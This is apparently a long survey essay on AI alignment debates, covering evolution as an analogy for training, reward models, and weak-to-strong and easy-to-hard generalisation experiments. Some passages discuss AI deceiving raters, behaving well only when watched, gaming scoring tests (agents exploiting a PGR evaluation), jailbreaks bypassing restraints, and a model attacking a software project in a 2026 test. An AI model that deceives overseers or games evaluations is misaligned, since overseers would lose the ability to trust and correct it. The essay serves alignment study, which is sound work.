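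Katja Grace's *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024) uses a still broader measure. She takes natural selection to favour whatever tends to exist, including ideas and tools as well as genes, and thinks humanity has a decent chance of lasting a very long time and spreading to other galaxies. One commenter objected that survival and expansion are useful for almost any goal, so humans would probably seek them whatever they had evolved to want. If an AI were equally good at surviving, that would not reassure people who had trained it to do something else.

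These writers agree on most of the facts, and their verdicts differ because they measure different things.

| What is measured | Standard | Verdict on humans |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction in the ancestral environment | Held-out | Success |
| Total copies of human genes so far | Specification, with fitness as a total | Great success |
| Each person's genetic share, compared with what they could achieve | Specification, with fitness as a share | Failure for most people |
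| Explicit pursuit of fitness | Intention, if a designer had meant people to want it | Failure, in the past as well as now |
| Inborn drives | Persistence | Success |

Humans can't have lost the goal of explicitly pursuing fitness, because ancient humans had never heard of fitness. On this measure, evolution is an example of training that never produced the intended motive, so it supports only one of the two readings of "capabilities generalise further than alignment". The intention standard also requires someone whose intentions count. Soares accepts that evolution can't want anything, but says this doesn't help, because an AI might find human wishes too incoherent to count as clear goals.

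### Was fitness ever the target?

Sotala traces the dispute to people treating fitness as the target of selection rather than as a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait. He imagines a breeder who has 100 moths and prefers pale ones. One gene affects their colour, and it has a pale version, B1, and a dark version, B2. The breeder lets the moths that look pale enough breed, and each of them passes on 100 copies of the gene.

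| Moth's two copies | Moths | Moths that breed | B1 copies passed on | B2 copies passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1, B1 | 36 | 36 | 3,600 | 0 |
| B1, B2 | 48 | 36 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| B2, B2 | 16 | 8 | 0 | 800 |

The original moths had 120 copies of B1 and 80 of B2, so the fitness of B1 is 5,400/120 = 45 and that of B2 is 2,600/80 = 32.5. The breeder was selecting for pale wings, and these numbers measure how strongly. If the breeder had preferred dark wings, B2 would have had the higher fitness. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) similarly finds that fitness can measure the intensity of selection under all four of its main definitions, and that biologists can therefore state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

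The traits that natural selection favours keep changing. Pollution blackened some English cities and gave dark moths better camouflage than pale ones, until the air became cleaner and the advantage reversed. Sotala concludes that selection gave humans many separate desires, including for sex, children and art, and that people still act on them. In a 2022 survey, 78% of people either had children or wanted them. Sotala adds that people limited the size of their families long before modern contraception. Among the Ayoreo foragers of Bolivia, anthropologists recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births.

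A commenter extended the argument to reinforcement learning. A standard algorithm called REINFORCE changes a network's parameters θ by the rule

θ_new = θ + α G ∇ log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in situation s, G is the reward that follows, and α is the step size. The last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely, so G only determines how far the parameters move. A mouse that keeps going to the corner of a maze after the cheese has moved is repeating exactly what training reinforced.

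Sotala's critics made two good replies. The first is that modern contraception did change what people could do, because pregnancy is dangerous and uses a lot of energy, which makes infanticide a poor substitute. The second is that dark moths became common because they survived and reproduced better, and pale moths later became common for the same reason. Similarly, the Go program AlphaGo had to change its tactics as its opponents improved, but it was always rewarded for winning.

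Both descriptions of selection are therefore defensible. Most people now neglect evolution's goal if it selected for fitness, but they have mostly kept to it if it selected for love of children and sweet food. Sotala draws a mildly optimistic conclusion, because training an AI to care about human values resembles selecting people to care about their offspring. That resemblance holds only if the developers manage to reward the caring itself, and they could reinforce something else by mistake, as the mouse's developers did.

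### Is evolution like training?

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope rejects the comparison altogether. He attributes the sudden rise in human capability to culture. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only small genetic changes pass to the next generation. Humans found a way to pass on their learning too. If a brain makes two updates a second for 20 years, that is about 1.2 billion updates in a generation. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives in the culture, culture accumulates improvements roughly 100,000 times faster than genes do.

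Pope argues that AI developers have no similar untapped reserve, because they already use most of their computing power to train the model itself and little to search for better designs. To repeat what happened to humans, they would have to create a learner whose objective leaves out human values, give it billions of times more optimisation power than the process that designed it, and leave it unsupervised.

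He also denies that modern humans are an example of a trained system in a new setting. Each person's brain learns from birth, and a child in a modern city learns from different experiences than a child did 100,000 years ago, so the two are separate training runs of the same design. On this view, the invention of contraception is not an example of good or bad generalisation, because the inventors' brains did not learn in the ancestral world.

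In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz answers that this should not reassure anyone. If human goals depend so heavily on the details of each training run, an AI's goals may too, and developers keep changing those details. Mowshowitz also thinks AIs that do AI research or gather their own training data would resemble humans building a culture. Pope had accepted that both activities could greatly speed up progress, but he expected a smaller jump than culture gave humans and saw no reason for either to break an AI's alignment.

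They mainly disagree about whether the human case is evidence about AI. Mowshowitz imagines a history in which civilisation took millions of years to develop and people consciously pursued their genetic fitness. He argues that anyone who learned of such a history would surely expect AI to go better, so the actual history must be at least slight evidence that AI will go worse. Pope answers that, given how evolution works, the human outcome was almost certain whether or not intelligent systems in general tend to diverge from their training, so it supports neither view. Mowshowitz concedes that if Pope is right about this, people should discuss the underlying mechanisms instead of evolution.

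Part of Pope's case therefore depends on how well we understand the human past. Other animals also teach and imitate, so poor transmission may not be all that held them back. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Steven Byrnes adds that progress requires people not only to pass on ideas but also to pick out the good ones and build on them. Pope's argument about separate training runs, the stronger half of his case, does not rely on this history.

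### A designer who comes back

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution differs too much from AI training to yield detailed lessons about it, so he replaces evolution with a demigod called Ev, who designs the human brain and body 100,000 years ago. She gives humans a learning algorithm and a set of inborn drives, such as a dislike of pain and a taste for sugar that grows with hunger. She wants each person to spread their genes about as well as they can, given how everyone else behaves. She tests the design in Africa, finds that it works, and leaves. Ev corresponds to the programmers, a human lifetime of learning corresponds to an AI's training, and the 100,000 years correspond to the time in which trained AIs act on their own.

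When Ev returns in 2025, she finds people who care deeply about the position of Jupiter or the design of a tattoo. Some alter her design by taking Ozempic because they dislike the appetite she gave them, or Adderall because they dislike how their attention works. The drive she gave them to explore the local landscape now leads people to play video games indoors. Byrnes sees people drifting towards things like ice cream, which satisfy their drives more directly than anything in the test environment could, although many still don't want to try cocaine.

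Suppose people replace their DNA with XNA, a cancer-proof substitute. Whether Ev should be pleased depends on what she wanted. If she wanted to spread DNA in particular, the change is a catastrophe, but if any molecule of heredity would do, it is fine. She would have designed the same humans for either goal, because nothing in ancient Africa distinguished the two. Byrnes says that readers can choose whichever goal they like for her, since she is fictional. She is surprised either way, because surprise depends only on what she had predicted.

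In Zack Davis's dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, Simplicia, the hopeful character, thinks that aliens who studied ancient humans could have foreseen that civilised humans would care about "sex and sugar and fun" rather than the frequency of their genes. That seems right about the broad motives, but hormonal birth control or Ozempic would have been much harder to foresee.

Selective breeding gives similar evidence from a process that people control. It is also closer to AI training, because breeders choose their animals' environment much as developers choose a model's training text. Dog breeders wanted loyal dogs and got them. But Davis's pessimist, Doomimir, mentions breeders who selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop and got aggressive hens that made their neighbours less productive. Simplicia answers that this surprises only people who have not thought carefully about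 what they are selecting for. Byrnes doubts that developers will think carefully enough, especially about AIs that can invent options nobody has considered.

The human case is therefore better evidence that behaviour is hard to predict after a large change than that it will go wrong. In discussing his essay, Sotala accepted that a motive that produces the intended behaviour in one context may not do so if the context changes enough. He rejected the stronger claim that human history shows AIs will by default end up far from what their developers wanted. One critic replied that pessimists need only the weaker claim.

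If very few outcomes are acceptable, an unpredictable one is almost certainly bad. Doomimir supposes that a survivable future requires developers to specify 100 bits of an AI's goals correctly, which a random choice would achieve about once in 10³⁰ attempts. Simplicia suspects that an approximation to human values would preserve much of what matters, in which case a surprise could be harmless or even welcome. We can't learn from human evolution what share of outcomes is acceptable.

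Developers can also watch what their AIs do and correct them, which Ev did not do once in 100,000 years. Byrnes accepts that this makes a big difference, as long as people can keep up with what the AIs are working out.

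## In what sense does alignment generalise further than capabilities?

Developers can correct an AI only if they can recognise when it does something bad. Optimists expect this to be the easy part, because people can usually recognise a good outcome long before they can bring one about. For example, most people would like a cure for Alzheimer's disease, but nobody yet knows how to make one. In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, Beren Millidge (2024) uses this difference to argue the opposite of the pessimists' claim.

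### Judging and doing

Millidge started from a remark, in a paper on training language models with human feedback, that a *reward model* usually generalises better than the language model it trains. A reward model is a network that predicts how much people would like a reply. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of replies, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to score well with it. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes reward models as proxy objectives, because they stand in for the human preferences they learned from.

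Reward models can also be very simple. A common design adds one layer to an existing language model. The language model turns a prompt x and a reply y into a list of numbers, h(x, y), and the added layer computes a score:

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

Here w holds one weight for each number in the list, and b is a constant. If the list has 4,096 numbers, the layer has 4,097 parameters. The language model under it might have 8 billion, about two million times as many. Millidge takes this difference in size as some evidence that judging is easier than acting. He adds that language models already judge whether an act is ethical about as well as people do.

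Checking a mathematical proof tends to take much less work than finding one. Most computer scientists believe this holds in general, but no one has proved it. Millidge sees the same pattern in people. Young children know very well when things are not going as they want, even in new situations, but they can do little about it. Adults criticise outcomes far more often than they improve them.

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes sums up the optimists' case with the example of a super-plague. He is certainly against making one, even though he doesn't know how. If developers can give an AI preferences at all, they can give it preferences about acts that nobody knows how to perform. Byrnes has doubts about how much this supports the optimists' case, but the example does show that an agent can have values about an act before it has the skill to perform it.

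Uncertainty is also easier to handle when judging outcomes than when acting. An AI that doesn't know whether an outcome would be good can assume the worst or ask someone, usually with little loss. But an agent that gives up whenever it is unsure how the world works will achieve almost nothing.

These arguments are not equally strong. The argument about children is weak, because a child judges by its own wishes, whereas an AI has to judge by other people's. The small size of the added layer is also less impressive than it looks, because the language model has already learned to represent most of what matters in a reply. Judging is easy for a system that already knows a great deal, and optimists have a second argument that depends on this.

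### A pointer to what the model already knows

Millidge thinks that a model learns human values mostly as a by-product of learning to predict text. People write about values constantly, so a network that predicts human text well must learn what people approve of and why. Developers then only need to build a *pointer*, something that makes the model act on concepts it already has, such as kindness. As evidence, optimists cite GPT-3, which cost millions of dollars to train but only thousands to tune to write summaries that people liked.

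A pointer could take little information to specify. Suppose a model has learned about a billion concepts, or 2³⁰. Picking out one of them takes 30 bits, so 30 yes-or-no answers could be enough if each ruled out half of the remaining candidates. Describing human values from scratch might take millions of bits. A developer with thousands of human comparisons could supply even the 100 bits that Doomimir thought developers must get right.

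Getting the right bits is harder, because even in a short specification, one wrong bit can pick out a different concept. "What is good for the user" and "what the user will rate highly" are similar concepts. If they agree on all 10,000 comparisons in the training data, the data can rule out almost every other concept and still not distinguish between these two.

The length of the pointer also depends on which concepts the AI has. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* contrasts two possibilities. If human concepts translate faithfully into the AI's own without becoming very long, many alignment methods might work. If a faithful translation is long, developers would need very high precision to instil it. A model trained mainly on human text probably has concepts close to ours, but we can be less confident about an AI that learned most of what it knows from its own experiments.

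### More of it for less work

In one forum debate, a defender of Millidge's view argued that it is harder for an AI to change the world than to learn human values. An opponent objected that "generalizes further" instead means "you get more of it for less work". The defender accepted this definition and said that alignment meets it too, because there is so much data on human values and values are easier to learn than an equivalent amount of skill.

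The opponent also mentioned *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. A jailbroken model is still capable. The defender replied that most jailbreaks are cases of people misusing a model, and that the model isn't pursuing bad goals of its own. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the model's skills carried over to an unusual prompt and its restraints didn't.

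The two sides were measuring different quantities, and each quantity gives its own result.

| What "further" measures | Values | Skills | Which goes further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of cases covered | Someone can oppose a super-plague without knowing how to make one | Making one takes detailed knowledge | Values |
| Data needed after training on human text | Thousands of comparisons may pick out a concept | A new skill may need much more practice | Values, if the model already has the right concept |
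| Reliability in governing what the AI does | Restraints can fail under a jailbreak | Skills survive the same prompt | Skills, in this case |

Millidge's evidence mostly concerns the range of cases and the amount of data needed. He uses "alignment" loosely, to include the ability to judge outcomes. But predicting what people would approve of falls under the reality standard, so pessimists would call it a capability. Millidge is therefore largely comparing two capabilities, judging and acting. He is probably right that judging is easier, but the pessimists' claim is about what an AI will try to do.

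Some of his evidence about acting is also out of date. In 2024 he could point to AI agents' poor performance on long tasks in realistic environments. Agents have since become much better, mainly at tasks whose results a computer can check, so the gap between judging and acting has narrowed most on those tasks.

### Does feedback correct values too?

Pessimists say that reality corrects false beliefs but not bad values. Optimists answer that preference data do correct values. A bad reply raises the loss whether it is factually wrong or unkind, and developers choose what the loss penalises. The corrections can also become finer as training goes on. For example, a model that has learned never to lie will get a poor rating if it tells the Nazis where someone is hiding, and it can learn the exception. As models improve, developers can use them to produce more and better examples of good behaviour.

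Pessimists reply that a loss corrects a model towards whatever earns a good rating, and deceiving the raters can earn one. Some optimists think this misunderstands what a rating does. If an AI tells someone that it hates dogs and then denies having said so, a penalty changes the network to make such denials less likely. The network may learn to be honest, or it may learn some stranger rule, but it need not start to want high ratings. Human brains also learn from reward, yet people don't generally spend their lives maximising it. This is a good objection to the assumption that an AI must value its own reward, but developers still have to find out which rule the penalty taught.

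Errors in the ratings are a more serious problem. According to *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a reward model can safely be slightly wrong if it is roughly right everywhere, but in many situations human ratings are predictably very far from what people want. There is even some doubt about what the ratings should match, because what people say they want often differs from what they choose, how happy they feel at the time and what they later wish they had chosen. One optimist replied that people are inconsistent mainly in borderline cases and will reliably say they don't want to be killed. That seems right, but it helps only if the raters can tell which plans would kill them.

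A judge can be accurate on average even when most of the plans it approves are bad. Suppose an AI proposes 100,000 plans, of which 100 are good. The judge approves 99% of the good plans and 1% of the bad ones.

| | Good plans approved | Bad plans approved | Share of approved plans that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge | 99 | 999 | 91% |
| Judge that rejects every doubtful plan | 50 | 1 | 2% |

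The second row shows the benefit of the caution that Millidge recommends. The cautious judge rejects half of the good plans and nearly all the bad ones. But this works only if the judge has doubts about the plans it would otherwise get wrong, and a rater whom an AI has deceived has no such doubts. Millidge warns that an AI trained directly against a reward model may discover inputs that the reward model scores wrongly, especially when the AI is a much more powerful network than the reward model.

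Optimists hope to use the AI's own abilities to improve the judge. For example, one AI could look for flaws in another's plan, so that progress in capabilities also improves oversight. Overseers can also inspect the AI's network and test it in imaginary situations, which it can't do to them. One pessimist replied that for oversight to work, exposing a deception would have to be easier than carrying it out in almost every case, because a system that searches hard for approval will find the exceptions. This objection is strongest against a plan that relies on approval alone, since an AI that fools the raters may still be caught if overseers can examine its network.

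### Knowing what happiness is without pursuing it

Yudkowsky once wrote about a genie that is asked to get someone's mother out of a building and does so by throwing her out of it. Language models rarely make this sort of mistake. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* presents the resulting dispute as a caricatured dialogue. One side says that AIs have turned out to understand common sense, so people at MIRI should be more hopeful. MIRI's side answers that it always argued the hard part was getting an AI to care about human values, not to understand them.

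The more careful optimists say that anyone can now ask a model whether an outcome is good and get an answer about as reliable as an average person's. They don't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. A critic pointed out that phoning a stranger would achieve the same. A model is more useful than a stranger, though, because developers can ask it a million questions and train another AI on its answers. But the answers then serve as a reward model, so they have to be roughly right in every situation the second AI might reach.

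An average person's answers may also be the wrong target. Some people use "human values" to mean what people say when asked, and others use it to mean what people would want after long and careful reflection. The intention standard contains a similar distinction, between what designers meant and what they would endorse. Reproducing everyday moral judgements well doesn't show that a model would also be right about what people would endorse on reflection.

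Soares's example of an AI with a subtly wrong concept of happiness shows how a system could understand what people mean without being motivated by it. If the AI also learned from books what people mean by "happy", it would have two concepts, one that guides its actions and one that it uses to explain the word. It could then correctly explain why people kept permanently on opioids are not happy, while continuing to supply the opioids. *Some reasons alignment doesn’t generalise well* likewise predicts that AIs' confusion about what their supervisors want will not be the main obstacle.

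Further reflection would not necessarily make the two concepts match. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI that keeps modifying itself will probably end up with stable preferences. The AI would then have no reason to see its goals as defective, even if people disliked them.

Optimists answer that a trained network may not have the separation Soares describes. Training adjusts a single set of parameters, and the ones that help a model recognise a kind answer may also help it write one. When developers train a model to flatter people less, it does flatter them less, and optimists ask how anyone knows that it is "only predicting" what people prefer. A chatbot gives a helpful answer by predicting what a helpful answer would be, so for a chatbot, predicting a preference and fulfilling it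 are nearly the same thing. The two may not be clearly separate in people either. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Quintin Pope argues that human values form by a fairly simple process, which resembles deep learning.

This is a good reason to expect understanding and action to go together on inputs similar to the training data, but a weaker reason to expect this on unfamiliar ones. A simple process can also produce bad values as easily as good ones. The chess program AlphaZero got a reward of +1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 for a draw, and from these rewards it learned detailed preferences among positions. If its programmers had swapped the signs, the same process would have taught it to lose.

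Some designs do turn knowledge into motive directly. A planning agent can choose the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(s | a) V(s),

where the sum runs over possible outcomes s, P(s | a) is the probability that the agent gives to s if it takes action a, and V(s) is how good it considers s. If developers replace V, the agent pursues something else without changing a single belief. They could therefore use a model's own judgements of good and bad as V, and the agent would act on them. It would also favour any outcome that V overrates, which brings back the problem of the judge.

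Millidge calls it trivial to make such an agent plan for a given V, but admits he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in the parts of an agent that act without planning. Current language models have no separate component labelled V, so the formula doesn't show where their values are or how to change them.

### How to tell understanding from motive

Asking a model moral questions tests only its understanding. To learn about its motives, researchers have to compare its answers with its behaviour, and the two sometimes differ. The crew-scheduling model that Baines and colleagues trained on a few profit-seeking examples still endorsed its charter after it had mostly stopped following the charter's rules. In a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model attacked a real software project, though when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. These cases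 count against the view that a network which represents a value will also act on it, but they don't show how often a network fails to do so.

Another way is to change something inside the network and observe the effect. Qureshi describes work by the AI researcher Owain Evans on *persona vectors*, which are internal representations of traits such as sycophancy. Researchers compare the network's internal activity on examples with and without the trait. In the simplest version, they subtract one average from the other to get a vector v. They can then replace the network's activity h with h + αv, adjusting the number α to strengthen or weaken the trait.

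Researchers could try the same with a model's concept of harm. They would find the vector that affects the model's answers to questions about harm, weaken it, and give the model a task in which it could hurt someone. If the model then acted less carefully, its judgements and actions would probably depend on the same representation. If only its answers changed, its judgements and actions would probably depend on different representations, as in Soares's example.

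Even a shared representation would not prove that the model cares about harm. A model that cares only about its ratings also needs a concept of harm, because raters punish harmful acts. To distinguish the two models, researchers would need situations in which raters reward a harmful act or punish a harmless one.

| What the researchers change | A model that cares about harm | A model that cares about its ratings |
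|---|---|---|
| They weaken its concept of harm | Becomes less careful | Becomes less careful |
| They let it cause harm that raters can't see | Still avoids harm | Stops avoiding harm |
| They have the raters approve of some harmful act | Still refuses | Does it |

The second test works only if the model believes nobody is watching. If it suspects a test, it may behave well to get good ratings, and the two models will look the same. The third test avoids this problem, but a model might go along with the raters because it thinks they know something it doesn't.

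Qureshi notes that the dial gives researchers some control over a behaviour but doesn't explain the model's full concept of something like "evil". A vector built from examples of insults and scams may therefore miss whatever the model would use to decide about a super-plague.

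## If people can check only easy cases, what makes an answer to a hard case correct?

Any rater can recognise an insult, but few could say whether a long research plan would help someone make a super-plague. Developers often have reliable labels only for cases like the insult, but they want a model they can trust on cases like the plan. *Easy-to-hard generalisation* means training on problems that people can check and relying on the model for problems that they can't. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) mentions specialised physics problems that even people with a PhD, or studying for one, can get wrong as much as 40% of the time.

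Researchers have studied the problem with two kinds of experiment. In easy-to-hard experiments, the training labels are correct but cover only easy questions. In weak-to-strong experiments, a weaker model replaces the human supervisor and labels all the training questions, often wrongly.

### Correct labels for easy questions only

Hase and colleagues took four sets of questions, ranging from primary-school science to university physics, and sorted them by measures such as school grade, expert rating and the number of reasoning steps. They gave Llama-2-70b, a language model with 70 billion parameters, eight or ten solved examples and then tested it on hard questions. Let U be its accuracy on the hard questions with no examples, E its accuracy after easy examples and H its accuracy after hard ones. Their measure of success is

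(E − U) / (H − U).

For instance, if U is 50%, E is 58% and H is 60%, easy examples recover 8 of the 10 percentage points, or 80% of the gap. In the experiments, they usually recovered between 70% and 100%.

Ten school questions can't teach a model university physics, so the researchers think the examples draw out knowledge it already had from earlier training, and that easy examples do this about as well as hard ones. The effect weakened when the examples and the test questions differed very widely in difficulty. On university science questions, the model recovered 74% of the gap after examples for 13-year-olds and 57% after examples for eight-year-olds.

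Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, used easy problems to train a judge as well as a solver. The problems came from competition mathematics and were graded from level 1 to level 5. They trained the judge, a reward model, to score solutions and their individual steps on problems at levels 1 to 3 only, then used it to choose among a solver's attempts at problems of every level. Suppose three of five attempts give the answer 12, with scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, and the other two give 15, with scores of 0.9 and 0.8. A simple vote picks 12, but a vote weighted by the scores picks 15, by 1.7 to 0.5.

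With the judge and 1,024 attempts per problem, a solver with 34 billion parameters scored 52.5% on a test that covered all five levels. Solvers of that size trained on the easy problems had scored at most 46.0% when a simple vote among 256 attempts chose the answer. The extra attempts may explain part of the difference, but the researchers also found a clear benefit from the judge when the number of attempts was equal. This is some evidence for the optimists' view that the ability to judge answers carries over to harder problems better than the ability to produce them.

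Later work is less encouraging. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty by how thousands of language models had performed on each question. They assumed that a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)),

so a model whose ability exceeds the difficulty by 2 succeeds about 88% of the time. They sorted each of six datasets into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level and tested them on the others. Training helped most at neighbouring levels and less as the distance grew. At large distances, it sometimes left a model worse than it had been without any training.

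The two sets of results may differ because the studies defined difficulty differently. Kordi and colleagues found that questions people consider easy are often hard for models, and vice versa. The easy questions in the study by Hase and colleagues may therefore have included many that are hard for models, which would make them better preparation for the test. That can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues also got similar results with one model-based measure of difficulty.

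For supervising AI, the human measure matters more, because it determines which answers people can check. But training on cases that are easy by this measure doesn't always give good results either. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2023) trained models on chess puzzles that people find easy. The models got better at somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did no better than before, and sometimes slightly worse.

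### A teacher who is often wrong

The main experiments by Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, used flawed labels instead. They trained a small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They then compared this larger model, the student, with a copy of the same model trained on true labels, whose score they call the ceiling. The *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, is

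PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 80% and the ceiling 90%, the PGR is 20/30, or about 0.67. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. In this example, a student with a PGR of 1 would still get one answer in ten wrong, because the ceiling is 90%.

PGR can also count ability the student already had as a gain from the supervisor's labels. Suppose the strong model would have scored 75% with no training. Then the weak labels raised its score by only 5 points out of a possible 15. To avoid this problem, Hase and colleagues chose an untrained strong model as their baseline, so their measure would be 0.33 here.

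Burns and colleagues found that students nearly always beat their supervisors. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, the PGR was typically about 0.5. In chess, it was near zero with the smallest supervisors and above 0.4 when supervisor and student were closer in size. It was usually only about 0.1 when the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. That task is the closest of the three to how developers align models. The researchers concluded that ordinary training on human feedback will probably work poorly for models much more capable than people.

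Results on language tasks improved when the loss included a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer, even when the supervisor disagrees. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this term raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. No method tested in the paper worked in every setting.

The students had probably encountered similar questions with good answers in their human-written training text, and knowledge that no human has written down might be harder to draw out. To test this, the researchers used image models trained on unlabelled pictures. AlexNet, an older image classifier, supervised one of them. AlexNet scored 56.6%, the student 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%, so the PGR was 7.6/18.3, or about 0.42. Weak labels can therefore draw out at least some knowledge that a model did not get from human descriptions.

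It is still odd that a student model trained to copy its teacher should outperform that teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three explanations from earlier theory. The student may be able to represent more than its teacher can, its training may penalise complicated rules more heavily, or its training may stop before it has absorbed the teacher's mistakes. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes a related result, that the student improves on its teacher when it cannot fit the teacher's mistakes.

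So more training can make the student worse. Burns and colleagues saw this on the chatbot task, where a student much larger than its supervisor often improved at first and then got worse before finishing one pass through the data. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches the same conclusion from theory and recommends against training the student for too long. In all these accounts, the student's success depends on the supervisor's mistakes being harder to learn than the truth.

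### Random mistakes and systematic ones

Some optimists think that mistakes are usually harder to learn than correct answers. In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, Simplicia points out that networks can learn to recognise handwritten digits even when each correct label comes with twenty unreliable ones. She asks why biased human ratings should lead to disaster rather than slightly worse performance.

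The experiment she has in mind is from *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), in which Rolnick, Veit and colleagues added up to 100 randomly labelled images for each correctly labelled one. Their best network still recognised over 90% of digits. This is possible because the correct label is still slightly more common than any other. There are ten digits, so about ten of the 100 random labels are right by chance. Images of a 7 are therefore labelled "7" about 11 times for every 10 times they are labelled, say, "3". With enough images, a network can detect this small difference. To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty.

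Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved a general version of this. Suppose there are K classes and each label is wrong with probability p, with all the wrong classes equally likely. The true class is the most common label if

1 − p > p / (K − 1), which means p < (K − 1)/K.

Below this limit, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as the data grow. For ten digits, the limit is 90% wrong labels, and in the experiment with 100 random labels, about 89% were wrong.

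Rolnick and colleagues also tried labels biased towards particular wrong digits, the test Simplicia cites. The network still did well as long as the correct label remained slightly more common than any other. But the chance of a wrong label depended only on the digit, not on the individual image. If the labellers had labelled every barred 7 as a 1, "1" would have been the most common label for barred sevens, and a network that can detect the bar would have learned the mistake.

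Suppose a supervisor answers 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the questions fall into ten equally common types. An idealised student learns the label the supervisor gives most often for each type.

| Supervisor's mistakes | Labels within each type | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 60% right in all ten types | 100% |
| Systematic | all right in six types, all wrong in four | 60% |
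| Some of both | 75% right in seven types, 25% right in three | 70% |

The supervisor in the last row makes many careless mistakes and misunderstands three types of question. The student doesn't repeat the careless mistakes, but it does worse than the supervisor on those three types because it gets them wrong every time.

Burns and colleagues found much the same with trained models. When they built supervisors whose mistakes the student could reproduce exactly, the student was hardly more accurate than its supervisors. When they replaced these mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. They then added random mistakes to the labels of a supervisor that the student could reproduce. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor had been without the added mistakes, so it had filtered out the random mistakes but kept the supervisor's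 own.

So Simplicia's argument works for careless raters, but not for raters who consistently prefer flattery or for the auditor who always approved duplicate expense claims. Human raters make both careless and consistent mistakes. The mistakes of small language models seem to fall somewhere between the two, and larger students copied them less often than smaller students did. That is encouraging, but the students had all been trained on text by people, and nobody had trained them to predict what small models say. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting human mistakes.

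Rolnick and colleagues also assumed that nobody was choosing the wrong labels to mislead the network. This is reasonable for photographs from the internet, but less so when a capable AI produces the work that people are rating. Training may have taught the AI to make bad work look good, and then the raters will be wrong on precisely the cases where it succeeds. According to *Trust Functions* (2026), confidently wrong labels also do far more damage under distribution shift, when the new data differ from the old. The paper treats the problem as finding out which of the weak teacher's labels to trust.

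### Who has the answer key?

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the true answers and withheld them from the model. They needed the answers to measure the ceiling, score the student and decide which methods to keep. For most tasks, they used the reality standard.

Without an answer key, it is hard to tell whether a student has improved on its supervisor. Suppose the supervisor who scores 60% and the student who scores 80% both answer 100 yes-or-no questions. They might disagree on 30 of them, with the student correcting 25 of the supervisor's mistakes and making 5 new ones. If the student had instead corrected 5 and made 25 new ones, it would have scored 40%, but they would still have disagreed on 30. Someone who sees only the two sets of answers can't distinguish these cases.

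Theorists have tried to say when disagreement is a good sign. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the basic inequality:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε).

The misfit is how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's labels, and ε is a remainder. If ε is small, a larger misfit guarantees a larger improvement. But proofs that ε is small often assume that the true rule is among those the student could learn. In the example above, ε would have to be large for the student who scored 40%.

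By 2026, AI agents were doing this research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues first spent seven days tuning four existing methods to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97. The original study had recovered only about a tenth of the gap on this task, although it used different models and data.

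The agents never saw the true labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR computed from those labels. In principle, an agent can learn a hidden label by changing one answer and checking whether the score rises. Wen and colleagues did see agents exploit the tests. In mathematics, for example, agents found that the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct, so they could score well without using the weak supervisor. The researchers therefore kept mathematics and coding for testing finished methods. Of the two methods they tested, one worked in both subjects and the other worked only in mathematics. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's own training system, the gain was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they had not found the right way to draw out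 the model's knowledge.

The researchers hope that methods agents find by pursuing a score will also help with problems that have no score, and they might. But anyone who used such a method on those problems would be trusting it because of its record on problems with scores, and so would again be betting that it generalises.

The chatbot task is also unusual because its "true" labels are the choices of human raters. A PGR of 1 would mean that the student predicts those choices as well as a model trained on them directly. If the raters prefer a flattering reply, that reply counts as correct. The experiment measures how well a weak model can stand in for people, but it can't show whether the people were right.

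### Reporting what is true or what people would believe

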